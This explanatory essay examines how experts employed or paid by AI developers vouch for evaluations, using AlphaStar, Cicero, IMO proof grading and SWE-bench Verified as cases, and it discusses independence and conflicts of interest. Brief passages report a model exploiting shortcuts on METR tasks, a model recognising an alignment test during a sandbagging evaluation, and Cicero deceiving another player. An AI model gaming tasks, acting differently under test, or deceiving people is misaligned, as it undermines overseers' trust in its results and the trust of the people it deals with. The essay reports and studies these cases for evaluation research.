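# Domain experts employed by AI developers to vouch for their evaluations

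## What is an expert vouching for when they approve an AI evaluation?

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that an AI system had reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It quotes the professional player Dario Wünsch, who said of the system's play under new limits on its speed and field of view that "it feels very fair". The companies that develop AI systems also run most of the tests that the public hears about, and they often report alongside a score that an expert, such as a player, physician, biologist or security researcher, approved of the test. Many of these experts work for the developer or are paid by it for the task. How much their approval adds to a result depends on what they approved and on their relationship to the developer at the time.

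### What the approval covers

A driving test is an evaluation in which somebody sets a task under fixed conditions (a route, a car, forty minutes) and records how the candidate does. People conclude from a pass that the candidate can drive safely alone, and the test's validity is the degree to which the result supports that conclusion. Suppose a driving school tests its own pupils and advertises with a retired examiner's assurance that everything was in order. The examiner's assurance is an attestation, which is a statement by a named or described expert that an evaluation was fair, correctly scored or correctly interpreted.

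An examiner who approves a driving school's test may mean only that the conditions were fair, with ordinary traffic and a route the pupils had not rehearsed. Or the examiner may have checked the marking and found that a rolling stop counted as a fault for everyone. Vouching that a pass means safe driving, as the school says it does, is a much larger claim, because it covers motorways and dark winter roads that were not on the route. An examiner can easily be right about the route and the marking but wrong about that larger claim.

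*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, takes its definition of validity from educational testing, where validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. The paper names two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the skill, as when a driving test includes no motorway, or the scores can depend on something other than the skill, as when a pupil has memorised the route. Anyone who calls a test valid therefore has to say what it is valid for. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same rule to software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good evidence on that task justifies relying on the software for that task, and a regulator should not permit reliance on it for anything else.

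The conditions of a test alone, including its rules, interface, time, tools and opponents or tasks, can greatly change an AI system's result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skill by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a tenfold increase in the budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget tried. An expert who approved the tasks in such a test without asking about the budget would have missed much of what determined the score.

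Scoring can fail even when the tasks are sound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates the longest tasks a system can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

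Interpretation is harder to check. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether the model GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when led to expect that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples from that condition, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its written reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment, versus none in the comparison condition. A reviewer could accept the scoring and still doubt how well the result predicts the model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test.

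The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the checking of developers' tests in a roughly similar way. Assessors may re-run a test to see whether the results hold, review whether the method measures what it claims to measure, or trace the reasoning from results to a conclusion about safety. For example, a "capture the flag" exercise in computer security may measure real offensive ability or merely skill at puzzles. To tell which, an assessor needs to know both computer security and the science of testing, and the forum says few people know both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that proof that an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method can support the intended claim. A domain expert therefore usually has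 the most authority on whether the test conditions were realistic, and less on what the score means. Readers can rarely tell from a single sentence of approval in a press release which of these questions the expert assessed.

### Why developers ask experts at all

Many fields have no agreed standard for a fair test, so an expert's judgement partly takes the place of one. The AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers. In safety testing, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols for outside evaluations, their scope, or how to disclose and act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without technical standards, assessors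 design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

Much of what experts know has also never been written down in a form that a test could use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biology experts who worked with a version of the company's models that refuses no request. They wrote their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. There was no answer key for these scores, so the experts had to draw on their own sense of where laboratory work goes wrong and which advice would get a beginner past the obstacle. OpenAI says it ran the exercise because fixed tests alone may miss this kind of judgement. Attacks on a model's safeguards can also depend on specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum mentions testers who know the alternative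 notations for chemical compounds.

Developers most need an expert's word in the areas where outsiders are least able to check it. Readers then have to rely on other evidence, such as the expert's record and relationship to the company.

### Who selects, who pays and who publishes

Kalkar and colleagues observe that the leading AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. The degree of control varies with the evaluator's relationship with the developer. The table gives the usual arrangement for each type of relationship, though individual contracts differ.

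| Expert's position | Who selects | Who pays | Who decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Developer | Developer, by salary | Developer |
| Co-author from outside | The developer's project team, by invitation | Varies: the developer, the expert's own employer, or nobody | The authors jointly, usually with the developer's staff in the lead |
| Paid consultant | Developer | Developer, by fee | Developer; the consultant normally owes it confidentiality |
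| Contracted grader | Developer | Developer, for a batch of marking | Developer, generally as pooled scores |
| Outside body with the developer as client | Developer | Developer, in money or free use of its models | The outside body writes its report; the developer often reviews it first |
| Outside body with other funders | The body chooses its staff; the developer decides whether to admit them | Donors, foundations or research grants | The outside body, within the terms of its access |
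| Public authority | The state chooses the staff; without a legal duty, the developer must also agree | Taxpayers | The authority, within the law and any agreement with the developer |

Employees and co-authors who join the project team count as staff experts here, because they help make the result they approve. Wünsch counts as one because Vinyals and colleagues identify him as part of the team and an author of the paper, although his listed affiliation is the esports organisation Team Liquid. Consultants and graders are contracted experts, outsiders whom the developer selects and pays for a particular task.

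For outside bodies, the terms of the contract matter more than the label. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and some decline it. No payment depends on the findings, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time. Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require them to submit publications for its "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpted clause does not limit refusals to those grounds.

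Outside funding also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can publish everything it finds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. An evaluator can reduce this problem by describing the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers still have to trust METR on this, though METR is a more credible source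 here than the companies would be.

Even government testers may need the company's permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the US and UK government AI testing institutes as voluntary. The governments choose and pay the testers, but the company can in principle end their access.

### Competence, access and independence

When a developer calls its reviewers "independent experts", it groups together competence, access and independence, though a reviewer can have one without the others. Competence is knowledge of the field and of how to test in it. An expert may have access only to the finished product, or also to earlier versions, internal records and the people who built the system. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as evaluators' ability to exercise their own judgement on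 method and interpretation, and to communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and data. In the strict sense, an independent reviewer is an expert whose appointment, pay and freedom to publish do not depend on the developer's approval of the findings.

A virologist may be paid to test the finished model through its ordinary interface and then send the report to the developer for approval. Such an expert has competence but little access or independence. Until recently, even specialist organisations often had similarly limited access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise long before release, while the company is using the model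 internally.

An engineer at the developer, by contrast, may have access to every training record and still not know which answer about a pathogen is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such knowledge can lie outside an AI developer's core capabilities. A member of the public may be independent of the company but have no training in the subject and only an ordinary chatbot account. Even official authority does not guarantee access. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment insurance agency for data on its automated system. The agency relied on an outside software company to answer such requests and failed to supply credible, complete and timely data. This impeded the audits that followed.

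Being named on the final report is a poor guide to how much of an evaluation an expert controlled. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and impersonation, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and became co-authors. Adan and colleagues find no documented case of the Kenyan institute running the models; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that those controlling the design of a test, but not the computing, data, funding and model access behind it, were never more than partly independent. They treat a provider's free computing credits as weaker support than a philanthropic grant, because the provider can withdraw the credits.

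Some newer arrangements try to improve access by embedding outside evaluators within the developer. These embedded assessors have employee-like access but are not staff experts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, under rules that define their access, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Such access can make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats access rights and evaluator independence as separate parts of the agreement, and warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment.

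### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie that could influence a judgement, whether or not it does. If the retired examiner's daughter owns the driving school, the examiner has a conflict, even if every mark on the form is correct. The term describes the examiner's position, so applying it doesn't accuse the examiner of anything or require anyone to investigate their character.

Rules on conflicts of interest work the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. It recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. These rules apply however scrupulous the auditor is. Sincerity does not remove the conflict either. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can shape what experts notice and which evidence they pursue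 without any conscious intent, and that forensic science built safeguards for this reason. Whether payment shifts judgement, and by how much, has to be tested by experiment.

Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest without receiving a fee or holding shares. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share social circles, and often schools of thought about AI risk, with developers' staff. An organisation that takes no money from a developer may still want to be invited back, and Adan and colleagues consider the pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access a threat to independence in itself.

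## How have game professionals vouched for matches between AI and people?

Dario Wünsch, who plays StarCraft II as TLO, was AlphaStar's opponent before he vouched for it. In December 2018 he lost all five games to an early version, and a week later his Team Liquid team-mate Grzegorz Komincz, or MaNa, lost five more. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. Many players then objected that the games had been unfair, so when DeepMind presented a more restricted AlphaStar that October, both the new terms and the new result needed defending.

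### The ten wins and the complaints

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and fights. Players view the map through a camera window that covers only part of it. They choose from three races with different units (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), and most professionals specialise in one. Speed matters a great deal, because a player with the smaller army can still win a battle by controlling each unit well. It is usually measured in actions per minute.

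The December version of AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the map directly from the game, so it never had to move a camera to see different parts of it. It also played only as Protoss, against Protoss, on a single map. This suited Komincz, a Protoss specialist, but Wünsch, a Zerg player, was using his second race.

DeepMind reported in January that AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and that it took 350 milliseconds on average to react. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions and not through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". On the day of the broadcast, Komincz played one more game, against a prototype that had to move a camera, and won. The prototype had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the versions that beat him in December, so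 its loss is weak evidence that those versions won because they didn't have to move a camera. DeepMind's internal rankings rated the camera version almost as strong as the version without one.

The averages were a poor guide to speed. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that Wünsch's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The announcement had quoted Komincz only on how impressed he was, but soon after the broadcast he explained the result differently from the company. He said that the games had contained few crucial decisions and attributed AlphaStar's victory to its mechanics, meaning its control of units.

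Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, tested the complaint on the replays that DeepMind had released. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270, and over its fastest five seconds it peaked at 495 a minute to his 615. These raw numbers seem to support DeepMind. But Komincz peaked early on, while flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building, perhaps to warm up his fingers, whereas AlphaStar peaked in the fight that probably won it the game, when nearly every action counted.

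Korzekwa then looked at 15 replays of matches between human professionals. The players mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding needless clicks and orders to buildings at base. In its five games against Komincz, AlphaStar exceeded 400 in 14 five-second stretches of combat and 500 in six, with perfect accuracy. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match and was probably the reason it won, but he thought this was harder to prove than many critics supposed. He had judged by eye which moments counted as combat, he was not an expert at the game, and his software sometimes mistimed events by a few seconds.

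Other critics tried to explain why DeepMind had set such loose limits on AlphaStar's speed. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and humans often click needlessly. According to Boing Boing, the blogger Aleksi Pietikäinen suggested that DeepMind had to raise the speed limit so that the system could get past this habit, and that AlphaStar then came to rely on bursts of superhuman speed. That is a guess about DeepMind's engineering, and a small penalty for each click during training might have removed the habit more easily. The complaint about the bursts doesn't depend on this guess. AlphaStar's defenders among the players replied that speed is useless without judgement, and that AlphaStar also chose its targets well and retreated at the right times. Speed and judgement may both have helped, so the December games couldn't show how much of AlphaStar's success came from good decisions.

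### The revised conditions

DeepMind next tested AlphaStar on the game's public European ladder, where players of similar strength meet online. This version had a camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's two leaders, had said in January that the limit then was 50 actions in any five seconds, or 600 a minute. He also said that the team had consulted Wünsch and the game's publisher, Blizzard, about speed before setting the January limits. Wünsch, who later approved the new conditions, had therefore also advised on the old ones, and his advice had not prevented the trouble.

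DeepMind counts a selection, an ability and a target together as one action, while the game's own counter may count them as three. AlphaStar could therefore stay within its limit of 264 actions a minute while the counter that players watch showed almost 800. However, moving the camera used up one of AlphaStar's 22 actions, and the game doesn't count camera movements.

AlphaStar's reactions were delayed in two ways. According to Vinyals and colleagues, about 110 milliseconds passed between a frame of the game and AlphaStar's response to it. AlphaStar also set in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later and occasionally several seconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events.

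The paper lists the differences from human play that remained. AlphaStar could select any set of units, while a human has to drag a box or prepare a group beforehand. It could aim more accurately than a human outside its camera view, but less accurately inside it. It also received some information as plain data that a human must remember or work out, such as the upgrades on an enemy's armour or the presence of a unit hidden behind another. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view at all, but the paper says only that certain actions, such as constructing buildings, had to be within it.

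### What Wünsch said, and from what position

Wünsch's two-paragraph statement appears in the methods section of the Nature paper. He says AlphaStar now feels very different from the version in the January show match. He finds its control very precise, but not beyond what a person could in theory manage. He thinks it plays better than humans in some respects and worse in others. Because of the camera, he says, it doesn't always catch everything when he attacks in several places at once. He also says he had advised the team to help make sure the system had no unfair advantages, and that overall it feels very fair.

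Most of this describes playing against AlphaStar, which Wünsch was in an excellent position to judge. Few people could have told so quickly whether an opponent's control of its army was beyond a human's. He had also followed the system through several versions. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that its play before the tighter limits was "a little bit degenerate", and that one perfectly executed attack with a single type of unit often ended the game. More varied strategies, he said, appeared soon after the limits came in. His experience with successive versions matters because Korzekwa, writing before the paper came out, had said he would trust limits that professionals had arrived at by repeatedly watching or playing the system, and would have less confidence in limits they had simply thought up. Korzekwa had tried to work out a fair figure from replays himself and found it hard.

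Wünsch's standard is lenient, however, because a human could in theory perform almost any single burst of accurate clicks. Korzekwa looked at what professionals actually do in combat, which gives a stricter limit. He noted that one professional had won a match without exceeding 215 actions a minute in any of the fights measured. A limit near that figure would be hard to dispute. Some players also wanted AlphaStar to suffer from misclicks. Vinyals and colleagues concede that such matches have no agreed standard of fairness, so Wünsch was saying only that this one met his own standard, which he had helped turn into rules.

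The paper also cites Wünsch's statement to support its claim that in practice AlphaStar does not seem to exploit its extra abilities in selecting and aiming. Wünsch says nothing specific there about selecting units or aiming outside the camera. His general impression that the control wasn't superhuman gives the claim some support, but counting such actions in the replays would have been a much better test.

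The Nature paper discloses that Wünsch was a team member and an author, and its list of contributions credits him and one other author with expertise in StarCraft II. DeepMind's public announcement is less clear. It says that AlphaStar played under "professionally approved conditions" and, further down, that "a professional player" had approved the interface and restrictions. According to the paper, several professionals and Blizzard employees were consulted, but the approval came from one man. The announcement does say that DeepMind set the limits in collaboration with Wünsch, and it includes him in the long list of team members at the end. But the label under his quotation reads only "Professional StarCraft II player", and the quotation leaves out his sentence about having advised the team, so somebody who read only the quotation would take him for an outsider.

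Neither the paper nor the announcements say whether DeepMind paid Wünsch, and his place on the team doesn't show that it did. The paper's competing-interests section discloses a provisional patent application by four authors and declares that the others have no competing interests. Most of those others were salaried DeepMind employees, so the declaration evidently didn't treat money from DeepMind as something to disclose. Wünsch could therefore have received a fee, only his expenses, or nothing. Even without payment, he plainly had an interest in the project, because he had advised on the limits he was assessing and was an author of the paper whose result depended on them.

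Komincz and another professional, Diego Schwimer, also provided quotes for the October announcement. The paper thanks both for their advice but does not list them as authors. Komincz said that the new limits made the games compelling, and that as a professional he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. Schwimer said AlphaStar had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals. Neither called the conditions fair in the quotes DeepMind published.

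### What the rest of the evidence settled

In their Nature paper, Vinyals and colleagues published speed figures for AlphaStar and for human players on the ladder, so readers did not have to rely on Wünsch's word. The figures use the game's count of effective actions, which is meant to exclude clicks that do nothing.

| Effective actions per minute | Average | Exceeded only 0.1% of the time | Maximum |
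|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, Terran | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Humans, Terran | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| AlphaStar, Protoss | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Humans, Protoss | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| AlphaStar, Zerg | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Humans, Zerg | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar took slightly more actions per minute than the humans on average, but its peaks were well below theirs. Human maximums such as 4,166 actions a minute are a poor basis for comparison because, as Korzekwa explains, a player can register commands at an enormous rate by holding down a key. The figures also don't separate combat, where he had found the problem in the December games, from the rest of play. Checking combat requires the replays, which DeepMind released for every game AlphaStar played online. Korzekwa had already looked at some replays shared by players who suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. In those, the peaks reached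 about 380 actions a minute and did not occur during combat.

The paper also describes an experiment in which the researchers trained versions of AlphaStar under different speed limits and rated them on the Elo scale, where a larger gap means a more one-sided match. With the real limit the rating was 1,540. Halving the limit barely changed it, to 1,536, and cutting it to a quarter lowered it to 1,419. Doubling the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411, and removing it altogether gave 1,392, possibly because the system spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of exploring strategies. These were shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss only, and the opponents were other programs. Still, if half the speed would have done nearly as well, it is hard to argue that AlphaStar owed its new strength to a generous limit. I think this experiment is a better answer to the speed critics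 than a statement from any player could have been, however independent.

The evidence for AlphaStar's strength came from the ladder. The final version played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to possibly face it but did not know when they had. The matchmaking system, not DeepMind, chose the opponents and maps. AlphaStar won 25 of its games as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg, and its ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 put it above 99.8% of ranked players. Wünsch also contributed to this part, in a way that anyone could check. To test their method of calculating ratings, the researchers applied it to his 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, against an official average of 6,336. His rating was a little higher than that of any version of AlphaStar.

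Anonymity gave AlphaStar one advantage, since opponents who didn't know they were facing a machine had no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses. Those who met it only once also had little chance to find them. The paper says that the games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play. This gap mattered because Komincz had beaten the January prototype by finding and exploiting a flaw. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar games on the ladder in which it walled itself into its base or stuck with tactics that were plainly failing. DeepMind stopped one earlier set of ladder games after 50 games because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's.

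The journal's referees came closest to being independent reviewers in this case. Nature names two of them, Dave Churchill and Santiago Ontañón, who had both published research on StarCraft programs. They reviewed the paper and did not supervise the matches, but DeepMind did not appoint them.

### Experts in four other games

In October 2015, the European Go champion Fan Hui lost 5–0 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in a formal match at the company's offices. According to the 2016 Nature paper on AlphaGo, Fan chose the time controls and playing conditions beforehand, and the match had an outside referee, Toby Manning. Fan wanted to win, so his acceptance of the conditions is better evidence that they were fair than most statements written after the event. However, a player may not know which conditions favour a program, and Fan won two of the five faster, informal games that he also played against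 AlphaGo. After the match he became an adviser to the AlphaGo team, and in 2017 he was an author of its paper on the successor program, AlphaGo Zero. His later praise of AlphaGo's play therefore came from a colleague of the people who built it, which shows that the date of an expert's remark can matter as much as the expert's name.

Vincent de Boer had a role much like Wünsch's. He is a former world champion at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and a co-author of the 2022 Science paper on DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program. DeepMind's announcement quoted him and, unlike the one for AlphaStar, identified him as a co-author beside the quotation. He said that after playing DeepNash himself he was not surprised by its high online ranking, and that he expected it to do very well in the human world championships. The ranking was based on 50 games against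 people on the Gravon website, of which DeepNash won 84%. His prediction about the championships concerned longer matches against opponents who could prepare, and readers had only his judgement to support it.

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, co-wrote the 2022 Science paper on Cicero. In Meta's announcement, he praised the program for carrying out its strategy ruthlessly without seeking revenge or annoying the other players. Such behaviour is harder to score than wins. The claim about Cicero's strength was supported by 40 anonymous games in an online league, where it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

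Meta's researchers also wrote that they had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 review of deception by AI systems. They pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan against England and then promised England its protection. According to the Science paper, Cicero wrote its messages to match the moves it planned at the time but could change its plans afterwards, which could explain some broken promises. The critics' example is more damaging because the plan against England came before the promise. Checking that order takes no expertise in Diplomacy. A champion can usefully say whether such conduct is normal in the game, where betrayal is part of play, but that would defend how Cicero played rather than the claim that it was honest.

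As co-authors, de Boer and Goff worked on the projects they praised, but co-authorship does not show whether either was paid. IBM, by contrast, hired Joel Benjamin, an American chess grandmaster, to help prepare Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Benjamin played practice games against it, advised on how it should evaluate positions and did much of the work on its library of opening moves. His job was to make Deep Blue stronger, and nobody presented him as a neutral judge of the match, which had its own arbiter.

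After losing the second game, Kasparov found some of the computer's moves so unlike a machine's that he suspected a person had intervened, and he demanded the logs of its calculations. Benjamin and his colleagues could deny this, but no expert on IBM's side could settle the matter, because they were the people who might have intervened. IBM did not give Kasparov the logs during the match but published them on its website later. Logs that a company has kept itself are still open to suspicion, but they can be examined move by move, and chess players have since been able to compare the disputed moves with those other programs choose in the same positions.

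## What is a score worth when the developer chose the graders?

In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued over the marking of five proofs, even though a written proof should be easier to check than Deep Blue's logs, because everything needed to judge it is on the page. The proofs answered problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Both companies announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems and earned 35 points out of 42. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 35 was also the lowest score that won a gold medal, so either model would have missed gold if it had lost one more point.

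### Two scores of 35

OpenAI arranged the grading of its own International Math Olympiad proofs. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes company researcher Alexander Wei's announcement that three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and that a score became final only when all three agreed. Wei did not name the graders or describe their ties to the company. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) mentions his remark that OpenAI employs many former contestants, so the graders could have been staff, paid outsiders or volunteers.

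DeepMind entered its model officially. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's coordinators, the officials who settle students' marks, graded the model's proofs by the criteria they use for students. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score of 35 points. DeepMind had not appointed the coordinators, so they were much closer to independent reviewers than OpenAI's medallists were.

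*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes how marks are normally decided. Each problem has a confidential marking scheme. Coordinators also hear from the national team leaders, and they consult one another and the "problem captains" to keep their marks consistent. In *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, Jackson (2025) reported an objection made at the time by Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's project. Luong argued that nobody could claim a medal without marking under the official guideline. He worked for a direct competitor, but he was right that one lost point would have turned OpenAI's gold into a silver.

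OpenAI's best reply is that it posted the proofs for anyone to read. A marking scheme matters most when a proof is incomplete and graders must decide how many points to deduct for a gap. A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any sensible scheme, so OpenAI's graders only had to decide whether each proof had a gap, and other mathematicians could then check their decision. One reader who commented on the coordinator's post went through both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 often went in circles. That reader had not worked through Problems 2 and 3. Publishing the proofs still answers doubts about the marking better than naming the graders would have. Only the contest can award a medal, but anyone with the proofs can check OpenAI's claim of a gold-level score.

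The official marking also covered only the finished proofs. Luong and Lockhart note at the end of their announcement that the olympiad's review did not validate DeepMind's system, its processes or the underlying model. Coordinators could not tell from the proofs how many attempts the model had made, what its instructions contained or whether it had kept to the time limit. DeepMind disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. OpenAI said its model had worked without tools or the internet. Neither company had posted its prompts when readers of the coordinator's post discussed the results, and the public had only each company's word for these evaluation conditions.

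The coordinator was sceptical of claims that coordinators had verified AI results. Company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge scripts on the spot, which is nothing like the usual process. The post names no company, and Dolinar's confirmation of DeepMind's score is stronger evidence than an informal judgement at a party. But the coordinator also complained that no formal rules governed AI entries. A company that did badly could say nothing, even though a student's mark is published when they score zero on a problem.

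OpenAI might have entered officially if it had been offered a version of the contest with proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post with the same title as DeepMind's, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the organisers invited the company to a version using Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language.

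Even perfect marking would not have settled what the scores meant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the two scores of 35 were weak evidence of recent progress.

### The graders of 2026

In 2026 more developers sent their proofs to the organisers. According to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their answers within a set time. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both reported perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its answers.

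NVIDIA's entry shows how much official graders can add. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system that marked its own proofs as it searched for better ones. After the contest, they had three models from other companies mark the proofs again. Both the system and the three models gave about 32 points, but the official graders gave 30, one more than the gold cutoff of 29. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point per problem. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the gap to a blind spot the models share.

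Their data also suggest how well a unanimity rule, like the one OpenAI used in 2025, can work. NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts, eight from each of two models, gave it full marks. The team tested this rule on 300 proofs, using the outside models' marks to decide which were correct. The rule accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 17% when the team required only 14 favourable verdicts, but it also rejected 81% of the correct ones. It still accepted one proof that deserved no points because a counterexample refuted its answer, and a third model then gave that proof full marks all eight times. Three human medallists probably have more varied weaknesses than three versions of one model, but their agreement is worth less if the same plausible step would mislead all of them.

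The system kept running after the deadline and found a better answer to Problem 6. A panel of mathematicians gave that answer four points out of seven. Without the official scheme, nobody can say whether the coordinators would have agreed, and Moshkov and colleagues call the mark unofficial. They describe the panel as independent, but one of the five people they thank for help with grading, the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, had worked with the team on its new set of test problems. The panel may therefore have been less independent than an auditor would be.

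Other teams had less extensive grading. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean. An AI judge supplied with published solutions marked its work, and then a former medallist marked the same work separately. For the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), AI models audited one another's proofs and three past medallists reviewed the audits. That project largely avoided the problem of partial credit by giving seven points for a complete argument and zero if any essential step lacked a proof. NDTV also repeats an investor's statement that four leading models scored 42 when he tried the problems on them, but it does not say who marked the answers.

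Mathematicians have since built First Proof, a test drawn from their own research in which developers choose neither the questions nor the graders. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right. An informal first batch in February 2026 had already shown why outside marking matters. OpenAI posted its model's attempts and at first thought the answer to the second problem, which had no answer key, was probably correct. Posting the attempt allowed others to correct it, and OpenAI concluded that the answer was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

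### Experts who approve the test instead of the answers

In most coding benchmarks a program marks the answers, so experts vouch for the program. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real fault in open-source software and asks it to change the code. Automated tests that the model doesn't see then check whether the change works. A test can be unfair if it requires something the description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name.

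OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of tasks that people had checked for faults. OpenAI had hired 93 software developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 tasks. Three of them rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. The developers flagged 38% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68% of the tasks in total and chose 500 of the rest. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original set to 33% on the new one. A developer gains from finding fault with tasks its model fails, but these faults were real, and other companies soon adopted the new set as a standard measure.

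In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description had not requested. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models had included some of the problems and their solutions, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

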